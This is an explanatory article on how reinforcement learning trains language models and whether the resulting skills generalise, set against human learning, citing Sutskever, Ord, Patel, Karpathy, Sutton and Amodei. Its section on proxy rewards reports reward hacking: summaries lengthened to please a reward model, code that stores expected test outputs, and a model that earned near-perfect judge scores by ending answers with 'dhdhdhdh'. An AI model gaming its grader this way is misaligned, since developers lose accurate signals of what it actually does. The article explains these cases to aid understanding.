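# How language models trained by reinforcement learning generalise, compared with people

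## How language models are trained by reward, and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, writes software and works through mathematics. The reward comes from a human rater, another AI model or an automatic test, and it stands in for what developers want, such as a helpful answer or sound code. Generalisation is the problem of whether the resulting skills and aims carry over to tasks outside training. People are a natural comparison because they also learn from imperfect rewards, such as exam marks and sales bonuses.

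### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Picking one, appending it to the text and repeating the process produces a response. Pre-training sets these probabilities and produces what is called the base model. An algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also known as weights, that determine its output) to make the token that came next in the text a little more probable each time.

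A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then mentioned the governor of Florida, and then produced stray fragments of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pre-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

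Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses token by token, with the same kind of update as in pre-training. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, a base model might continue with a list of similar questions, while a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". A person or another model must first write the good responses. For many qualities, such as tone or tact, people find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

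Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* explains that the dataset supplies only prompts, and the system generates its own training signal by producing responses and scoring them.

### One prompt through one update

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The policy generates eight complete attempts, or rollouts, which differ because each token is picked at random according to the model's probabilities. A checking program compares the final number in each rollout with the correct answer, 408, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Say two rollouts are right and six are wrong.

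The next step is to compare each rollout with its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced the now common recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

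$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y_i$ more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. GRPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its previous value in a single step. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy on a new batch of prompts, so the training data are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated them. DeepSeekMath used questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 rollouts per question.

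If all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the grader scores only the finished response, every token in it gets the same advantage, so training on a correct solution makes any pointless digression in it more likely, along with the reasoning that produced the answer. The model also can't be rewarded for a good response it never samples.

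Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) isolated that last effect in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding small models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of responses before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and its rate was still zero afterwards. More detailed rewards can reduce this limitation. On a single competition mathematics problem, right-or-wrong scoring raised another small model from 3.9% correct to 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The researchers could write an accurate partial-credit scheme because it had to cover only one problem, which is not the case in ordinary training.

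### The objective

Repeated updates of this kind push the policy towards a higher average reward. Most accounts of the method add a second term that holds it back:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The outer expectation averages over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The first term inside is the expected reward: the average score $r(x,y)$ over responses that the current policy produces. The second term involves a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference:

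$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference gives a response a probability of 1% and the policy has raised it to 10%, the logarithm is about 2.3. Multiplying this by the weight $\beta$ gives the penalty subtracted from the reward. At $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty is about 0.09, which is small compared with the 1 point for a correct answer.

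The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. The reference model produces ordinary, fluent text, and staying close to it keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward is most reliable.

How tightly $\beta$ binds is clearest from the exact solution of the objective, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out:

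$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The better response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why a small change in $\beta$ can produce a very different model.

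The penalty is common but not universal. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for mathematics with software tools, leaves it out. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps it for tasks with checkable answers but drops it from the main runs on other tasks. Two experiments called "reinforcement learning" may therefore differ in whether anything keeps the trained policy close to its starting point.

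### Who or what assigns the reward

The update rule is the same wherever the number $r$ comes from. The grader may be a person (RLHF), a model (RLAIF) or a program (RLVR).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward derives from human judgements. People cannot score millions of rollouts one by one, so developers first collect comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better. They then train a reward model to predict those choices. The standard assumption is that the probability of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

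$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means about 73%, and 2 means about 88%. Once trained, the reward model scores as many rollouts as the policy can produce.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI model makes the judgements, often by applying written principles. AI judgements cost far less than human ones, but any bias in the AI judge passes into the reward.

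Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program as the grader, as in the multiplication example. The program might compare a final answer with a known one or run code against tests. Liu and colleagues write that these rewards are less noisy than human preferences, but that the model may rarely succeed on hard problems, and that checking correctness captures little of helpfulness, safety or tone.

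Developers combine these methods, and the mix has changed quickly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, with supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and RLHF, using about 31,000 prompts in the last stage. In 2024, Tülu 3 added a short RLVR stage of around 10,000 prompts after about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. Training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, centred on large-scale RLVR, followed by further supervised fine-tuning and a mixed round of reinforcement learning.

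### The scale of training in late 2026

In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. Overall, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pre-training, much of it to generate rollouts. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) put current practice at about a million training environments (tasks with their own tools and graders, in which a model acts over many steps). Big runs occupy more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, for weeks.

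The lecture compares three models by GPU-hours:

| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

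Beam's reinforcement learning alone involved more than 100 million rollouts. Lambert notes that GPU-hours overstate the change somewhat, because processors do less arithmetic per hour when generating rollouts than in pre-training. The lecture also reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates of a similar shift at the largest companies. By these estimates, pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

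Few outside researchers can work at this scale. Lambert (2026) warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the resources required are putting complete frontier training out of reach. Controlled experiments like the film-quotation test therefore tend to use models of a few billion parameters and short training runs, so readers have to judge how far each result applies to a model like Beam.

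### When the score and the goal come apart

The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true objective is what the trainers want, and no one can write it down completely. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make the measure a target.

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model built from the comparisons of about 80 hired labellers. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and over training the models' summaries grew until they reached the maximum length allowed. Judges preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length, so most of the gain was real improvement and some of it was due to length.

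Extra length is fairly harmless in a summary and may well make it more informative. But when the same policy was optimised much harder against the same reward model, it produced text such as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" to summarise a post by someone who wondered whether 28 was too late to start. No labeller had asked for that style. The reward model had learned from a narrow range of ordinary summaries, so its scores were unreliable on the strange ones the policy now produced.

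Reward hacking is earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. It can occur under any grader. For example, a program that runs ten software tests will give full marks to code that merely stores the ten expected outputs. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better results. Both terms apply regardless of the model's motives. If longer summaries earn more reward, training will lengthen summaries whether or not the model represents the existence of a grader. Reward-seeking is the narrower case in which a model chooses its actions according to what it believes its grader rewards.

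### Four questions in one word

Reinforcement learning can "generalise" in at least four senses, and a model can do well in one and badly in another.

One question is whether a model keeps its old abilities, since training on mathematics changes the same parameters that support translation and conversation. Clay and colleagues gave a model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Scores outside mathematics fell much less, from about 65% to 62% on general knowledge and from 79% to 77% on instruction-following. With random rewards on a broad set of prompts, all three scores collapsed. Random rewards are an extreme case, but the comparison shows that the range of prompts affects how widely a bad reward damages a model's abilities.

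Transfer means improvement on tasks that were absent from training, which is different from keeping an old skill. For example, the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's summarisation models used only Reddit posts, but the models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which are more than twice as long and in a different style. Such a result is stronger evidence of transfer if the new task is very different from the training task and the base model could not already do it. In this case, the pre-training data already included plenty of news.

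Learners also differ in sample efficiency, the amount of experience they need to learn something new. A learner that can eventually master any task might still need a thousand times as many attempts as another. OpenAI's summarisers went through a million training episodes, each consisting of one summary and one reward.

How language models compare with people depends on what counts as learning. Reinforcement learning, like pre-training, is learning in the weights, which means it makes lasting changes to the model's parameters. A model can also adapt within a single session while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Given three examples of an invented code in its input, it may decode a fourth. In-context learning can need very few examples, but what the model learned is lost in a new session unless someone supplies the examples again. A person who learns a card game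 in the afternoon can play it that evening and will probably remember it next month. In a language model, these two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, so a fair comparison requires specifying which one it measures.

It can also be unclear what aim a model has learned. A summariser that has learned to inform its readers and one that has learned to write at length may earn identical rewards throughout training if the longer summaries are also the more informative ones. They differ when a post needs only a one-sentence summary. Strong transfer does not solve this problem, because a model could carry its skill intact to new tasks and use it for something its trainers never intended. More training of the same kind cannot be relied on to correct the error either, because a grader who prefers length will reward the long summary even for such a post.

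## The view that reinforcement learning makes narrow learners

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it was trained on but helps it little on others. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, argued this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He was puzzled that models passed hard tests but still failed at simple work. In his example, a user points out a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second, the model brings back the first.

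### Two programming students

Sutskever asks Patel to imagine two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, so he practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and memorises every technique. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever written and then generate variations. He is not surprised that this much preparation for one activity does not carry over to others.

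The story shows that people with equal scores can differ in ability. The second student was evidently more gifted to begin with, so the story does not show that long practice makes anyone narrow. When Patel asked what that student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

His other explanation concerns the choice of training tasks. Pre-training uses all the text that developers can get, so they have little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they must decide which tasks to build, and Sutskever suspects that people who want good scores on release day take their ideas from the tests. He offered this as an inference, partly "from what I hear", and gave no figures. It explains the puzzle only if models also generalise poorly, because otherwise training on test-like tasks would make them good at ordinary work too.

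Patel has since pointed to the training data that laboratories buy. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) describes job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply it. Some of the jobs involve turning old documents into polished Word files, for example, while others are for lawyers to write realistic merger reviews. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. During training, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

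In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI laboratories would have little reason to spend this money teaching models each skill in advance if they expected models to pick up skills on the job soon. He is guessing at their beliefs from what they actually spend. A company that expected broad transfer might still pay for extra training in its most profitable uses, and Patel grants that teaching a model to use a web browser once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. But he argues that much of a job is too specific to one workplace to teach in advance. He recalls a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel's point was that nobody would build a separate training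 pipeline for each small task in one laboratory, whereas a human employee can learn these tasks without one.

### How much one verdict can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a mechanism in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025). He compared how much information, in bits, pre-training and reinforcement learning supply for each token a model processes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

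At the start of pre-training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Later, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

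A pass-or-fail grader supplies one verdict for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the verdict is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 50% this equals 1 bit, its maximum. At 5% it is much lower:

$$H(0.05) = 0.05 \times 4.32 + 0.95 \times 0.074 \approx 0.29$$

When a model succeeds 5% of the time, a success provides 4.32 bits of information, but it happens only once in twenty attempts on average. The other nineteen attempts are failures, which were already likely given the model's record, so each provides only 0.074 bits. The average is 0.29 bits per attempt, and because the formula is symmetrical, it is the same for a model that succeeds 95% of the time. At a 99% success rate, the average falls to 0.08 bits, which matters because many practical uses need models to be at least that reliable.

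The last quantity is the length of an attempt. DeepSeek R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord took 10,000 as a conservative figure for training on reasoning. For long software tasks, he started from a test in which the evaluator METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and guessed that a million of these might be output. Unlike the lower figure, which is based on published measurements, the upper one is extrapolated from a test budget to a training run.

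| Training signal | Most information per token | Shortfall against late pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, late in pre-training | about 3 bits | none |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens, 50% success | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens, 5% success | 0.00003 bits | about 100,000 times |
| Pass or fail after 1,000,000 tokens, 50% success | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times |

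If a program had marked 100 million of Beam's rollouts pass or fail, the marks would have contained at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. By comparison, ten trillion tokens of text at 3 bits each contain nearly 4 terabytes.

As Ord says, these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn. To check whether pre-training comes close to its ceiling, he used rough figures for GPT-4 of about $10^{12}$ parameters, able to store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and about $10^{13}$ training tokens. This gives a capacity of 3 bits per token, which matches his estimate. The match looks partly lucky. For a different purpose, Patel did the same division for Meta's Llama 3 70B in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) and got 0.075 bits per token. That model is much smaller and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it cannot have stored anything close to 3 bits from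 each. The gap between pre-training and reinforcement learning remains, but its size depends heavily on the model. Measured against 0.075 bits per token, reinforcement learning falls short by a factor of about 750 for the shorter attempts and 75,000 for the longer ones.

Ord gives other reasons for caution. Graders can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The partial-credit experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests that even a few bits can matter a great deal. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always worth knowing whether a solution worked, while many of the bits in pre-training encode details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Beren Millidge repeats the basic argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026)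 and asks why reinforcement learning works anyway.

### From few bits to narrow skills

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning gives depth in the areas it trains and little breadth beyond them, which would reconcile his calculation with the method's plain success in mathematics and software. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that no developer selected, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction, so a better score on one subject used to indicate improvement on many others. Reinforcement learning concentrates its few bits of information on subjects that developers chose, often the same ones on which they report scores.

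His precedents come from game-playing systems. Google DeepMind's early agents reached superhuman scores on Atari video games, but training on one game usually got in the way of learning another. A system that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses. These agents began with no knowledge, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning with a broad base of skills. It is still an open question how the new training affects those skills.

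The number of bits a model learns from an attempt doesn't determine how widely the lesson applies. One bit could make a model slightly more likely to check its work, a habit that helps with almost any task, or slightly more likely to use a trick that solves one type of puzzle. Ord calculates how much a model can learn from an attempt, and he calls the step from there to how widely the lesson applies a "hypothesis".

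Patel raised the Atari point with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Sutton did not accept that it showed a limit of the method. He said that DeepMind's researchers had not been trying to build one agent for all games. He added that a person has a single life in which chess and video games are different situations, and that a reinforcement learner could be set up the same way.

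Sutton's criticism is broader than Ord's. He holds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the training problems but does nothing to favour solutions that would carry over to new ones. If a model does generalise well, he argues, that is because researchers kept adjusting the design until it did. As evidence he cites catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. That tendency is well established, but he gave no experiment to support the much stronger claim that nothing in current algorithms promotes good generalisation. That claim would also count against pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which use gradient descent too, so it gives no reason to single out reinforcement learning.

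### Learning before the result is in

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, objects to how the algorithm uses the single reward it gets for each attempt. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he told Patel that it amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". The update reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt along with the useful steps. Over many attempts, much of this noise cancels out, because useless steps also appear in failed attempts, where the update makes them less likely. But this takes extra attempts, so the criticism applies mainly to sample efficiency. After solving a problem, a person reviews the work and decides which parts went well, and Karpathy knew of no equivalent in the language models of the time.

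A value function is the standard way to learn before the result is in. It estimates the final reward $R$ that a learner can expect from its present situation $s$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

Suppose a model is partway through a proof with a 60% chance of success. It then tries an approach that turns out to be a dead end, and the estimate falls to 10%. The change is

$$\delta = V(s_{\text{after}}) - V(s_{\text{before}}) = 0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$$

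and the learner can use this number to discourage the bad step at once, without finishing the proof. Sutton, who developed the technique under the name temporal-difference learning, explains it with chess. Capturing a piece raises a player's estimate of winning, and the rise reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks the founder of a company learns in the same way over ten years, long before anyone knows whether the business will pay off.

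Sutskever thinks that people have an unusually robust value function, and that this helps to explain why they learn so well. A teenager learning to drive has no external grader but senses immediately how badly the drive is going, and can manage after about ten hours. He suspects that evolution built part of this sense into the emotions. As evidence, he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A single case recalled in conversation makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish it, since an injury that removes emotion may well damage other things.

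The idea also leaves part of the difference unexplained. Sutskever himself says that anything a learner can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. That would explain why people need fewer attempts, but not why their skills apply more widely. A new driver's sense of how the drive is going is useful only if it is already accurate in situations the driver has never met. Such a value function is itself an example of good generalisation, so using it to explain how people generalise their skills leaves open how they generalise their judgements.

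Building a value function for language models has proved difficult. Patel mentioned that DeepSeek doubted a model could learn to predict success from a half-finished solution, because a wrong idea often leads to a correction. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. Karpathy described an attempt to have a language model grade the solutions of a model in training. The reward suddenly became almost perfect because the model in training had discovered that the judge gave full marks to answers ending in "dhdhdhdh".

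Sutton and Karpathy also disagree with Sutskever, and with each other, about how people learn. Sutton thinks that reward is a small though crucial part of human learning. In his view, people mostly learn what leads to what by acting and observing the result, and every observation can teach them something, with or without a reward. Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning to solve problems and thinks its role is largely limited to motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop. None of the three offered measurements to decide between these accounts.

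### Whether people simply inherit it

An obvious objection to comparisons of this kind is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution may have given people what pre-training gives a model. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, since our ancestors needed both. He recalls that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving.

He does not accept the evolutionary explanation for mathematics and programming. Both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably and from little data. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, and that their advantage is not mainly inherited knowledge. The argument counts against an inborn talent for programming itself. It is weaker against the possibility that programming draws on older abilities, such as following a sequence of causes or keeping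 track of objects, which evolution had plenty of time to refine.

Patel also argues from the size of the human genome. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its roughly 3 billion letters, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Because the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network, he thinks evolution supplied the learning procedure and each person learns afresh. Karpathy's counterexample is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Evolution can evidently encode complicated behaviour in a small genome, though nobody knows how. The size argument rules out inheriting a full set of parameters, but people could still inherit a compact and very useful head start.

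Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning would close the gap, but he declined to describe it. His company had raised $3 billion and is pursuing his ideas about generalisation, so he has a commercial reason to believe in the principle and to keep it secret. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the gap harder to close.

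### Tasks that nobody can repeat a thousand times

Patel's 2026 essay on learning at work argues that reinforcement learning can reach a field only if a program can check the result and developers can run a great many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. He calls the second property being "grindable". Programming has it, because a developer can remove a feature from a piece of software, make a thousand copies and set an agent to work on each.

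Patel's evidence is that models were learning to operate ordinary websites and applications much more slowly than they were learning to program, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through or a form arrived. A thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build replicas of such sites, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expects this problem to ease once models can write accurate replicas themselves. He acknowledges that the comparison with programming does not isolate the effect of repetition, because models also see less high-quality visual material in pre-training, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens.

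He sees no such solution for other kinds of work. Building a business, winning court cases and getting a candidate elected all depend on how the outside world responds. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed to see whether it mattered. A learner in these fields has to learn from little experience, but Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He would rather have models learn from their work after release, for example through self-distillation, in which a model trains to reproduce what it worked out during a long session.

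According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce a general problem-solver that can also handle unrepeatable ones. He calls this an open empirical question. He doubts the bet will succeed mainly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long tasks, but adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining why performance declines as the input gets longer, and a model could have that weakness and still be good at planning. A direct test would train a model on short tasks and then give it long tasks that fit well within the input length it was trained on.

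### What the view predicts

Ord's hypothesis predicts that as reinforcement learning makes up more of training, scores in the chosen subjects will keep rising while scores in other subjects fall behind. Developers discovered some of GPT-3's and GPT-4's abilities only after the public tried the models, and Ord expects far fewer such discoveries in future. Patel's argument implies that progress in a field depends on how cheaply developers can copy its tasks. Models should quickly get better at using websites once good replicas exist, but their skill at running a business should lag even if developers spend vastly more on training environments.

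Sutskever's forecast is harder to check. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and a system that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. But he also expected current models to keep improving and earn their makers huge revenues, so continued progress alone would not refute him.

Fast progress in a trained field does not settle much either. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. By April 2026 he was describing an OpenAI coding model that could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the "dramatic strides" to the fact that tests can check code automatically and businesses pay well for it. The narrow view would lead one to expect this progress, but so would any view on which reinforcement learning works. The views differ on how models will perform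 in fields that received no such training.

Sutton has started a company based on his position, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience, and that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". But Sutton conceded in his interview with Patel that gradient descent finds the general solution when it is the only one that solves all the training problems. So if the set of tasks is large and varied enough, there might be no narrow solution for a model to find.

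## The view that reinforcement learning on enough tasks makes general learners

Several leading laboratories are betting that no narrow solution will work for a model trained on a large and varied enough set of tasks. Dario Amodei made this case to Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic builds training environments for a wide range of tasks "because we want to generalize", not to teach the model every skill, and that developers earlier collected a wide range of text for the same reason.

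*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues, proposes an earlier and bolder version of this idea. Its hypothesis is that an agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward could develop most of the abilities that make up intelligence, including generalisation. An agent in a complex world keeps meeting new situations, so it must generalise to keep earning reward. The hypothesis is about agents that keep learning, and language models mostly stop learning when training ends, so Sutton can hold it and still doubt that these models generalise well.

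### What laboratory researchers report

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can check to tasks it cannot. Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Second Half* that "RL finally generalizes", and credited the use of language and reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026) that better mathematical reasoning carries over to AI research. He added that many of OpenAI's best researchers come from mathematics and other theoretical fields, which is evidence about people rather than models.

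The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is a more concrete case. Google DeepMind had a specialised system for formal proofs, AlphaProof, but set it aside for the 2025 contest and applied reinforcement learning to its general model, Gemini. Yi Tay, who helped lead the work, describes the choice in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. The team trained the competing model in about a week, and it reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI's team also avoided formal proof tools and used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. So the method can work on written proofs, which no simple program can mark, but these results don't show how far the skill extends beyond mathematics.

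These researchers have seen unpublished results and have worked for companies that sell the models. None of them described a controlled comparison. Pachocki's interviewer suggested that outsiders had not yet seen clear generalisation and that the method seemed to improve one thing at a time. Pachocki replied that OpenAI was buying a lot of computing power, and gave no counterexample.

Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, was more specific in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He thinks that improvement spreads between tasks that share a skill, whatever their subject. A model that does well in mathematics contests will probably do well in programming contests, and one that seldom admits ignorance will invent facts in every field. But contest skill does not make a model good at consulting or finance, because a consultant must work out what the client wants and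 then find the information, whereas a contest problem contains everything needed to solve it. Skills can also conflict. If a user mistypes a filename, a model that follows instructions to the letter may edit the wrong file, whereas a person would notice the mistake.

Dubois's account is more modest than Yao's slogan and easier to test. It implies that reinforcement learning will produce a general learner only if the training tasks exercise the skills that most work has in common.

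### Paying for training once

Tay puts the gap in sample efficiency between people and models at a factor of about 100 million, even wider than Patel's estimate. Defenders of current methods can accept either figure, because developers pay for training once and then run as many copies of the model as they like:

$$\text{cost per session} = \frac{C}{N} + c$$

Here $C$ is the cost of training, $N$ is the number of user sessions, and $c$ is the cost of running one session. Beam's 7.1 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, spread over a billion sessions, would come to about 26 GPU-seconds per session. As Amodei told Patel, "once you learn all those skills, you have them." Human training doesn't spread in this way, since every new surgeon has to start from the beginning.

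Amodei also thinks that people compare the wrong stages of learning. A language model starts from random parameters, while a newborn's brain already has much of its structure. He therefore places pre-training and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in life, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the fair test of a finished model is how quickly it learns within a session. He admits that he cannot fully explain the difference in sample efficiency.

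The argument about cost holds if $N$ is large. Millions of sessions use the ability to write Python, but very few use knowledge of how one laboratory prepares its slides. The model has to learn skills of the second kind on the job, from its input. Patel objected that new employees often take six months to become useful. Amodei answered that a model can read an entire code base into its input and learn at once what might take a programmer those six months. Patel thought programming was unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei's answer therefore applies to other jobs only to the extent that somebody has written down what the work involves.

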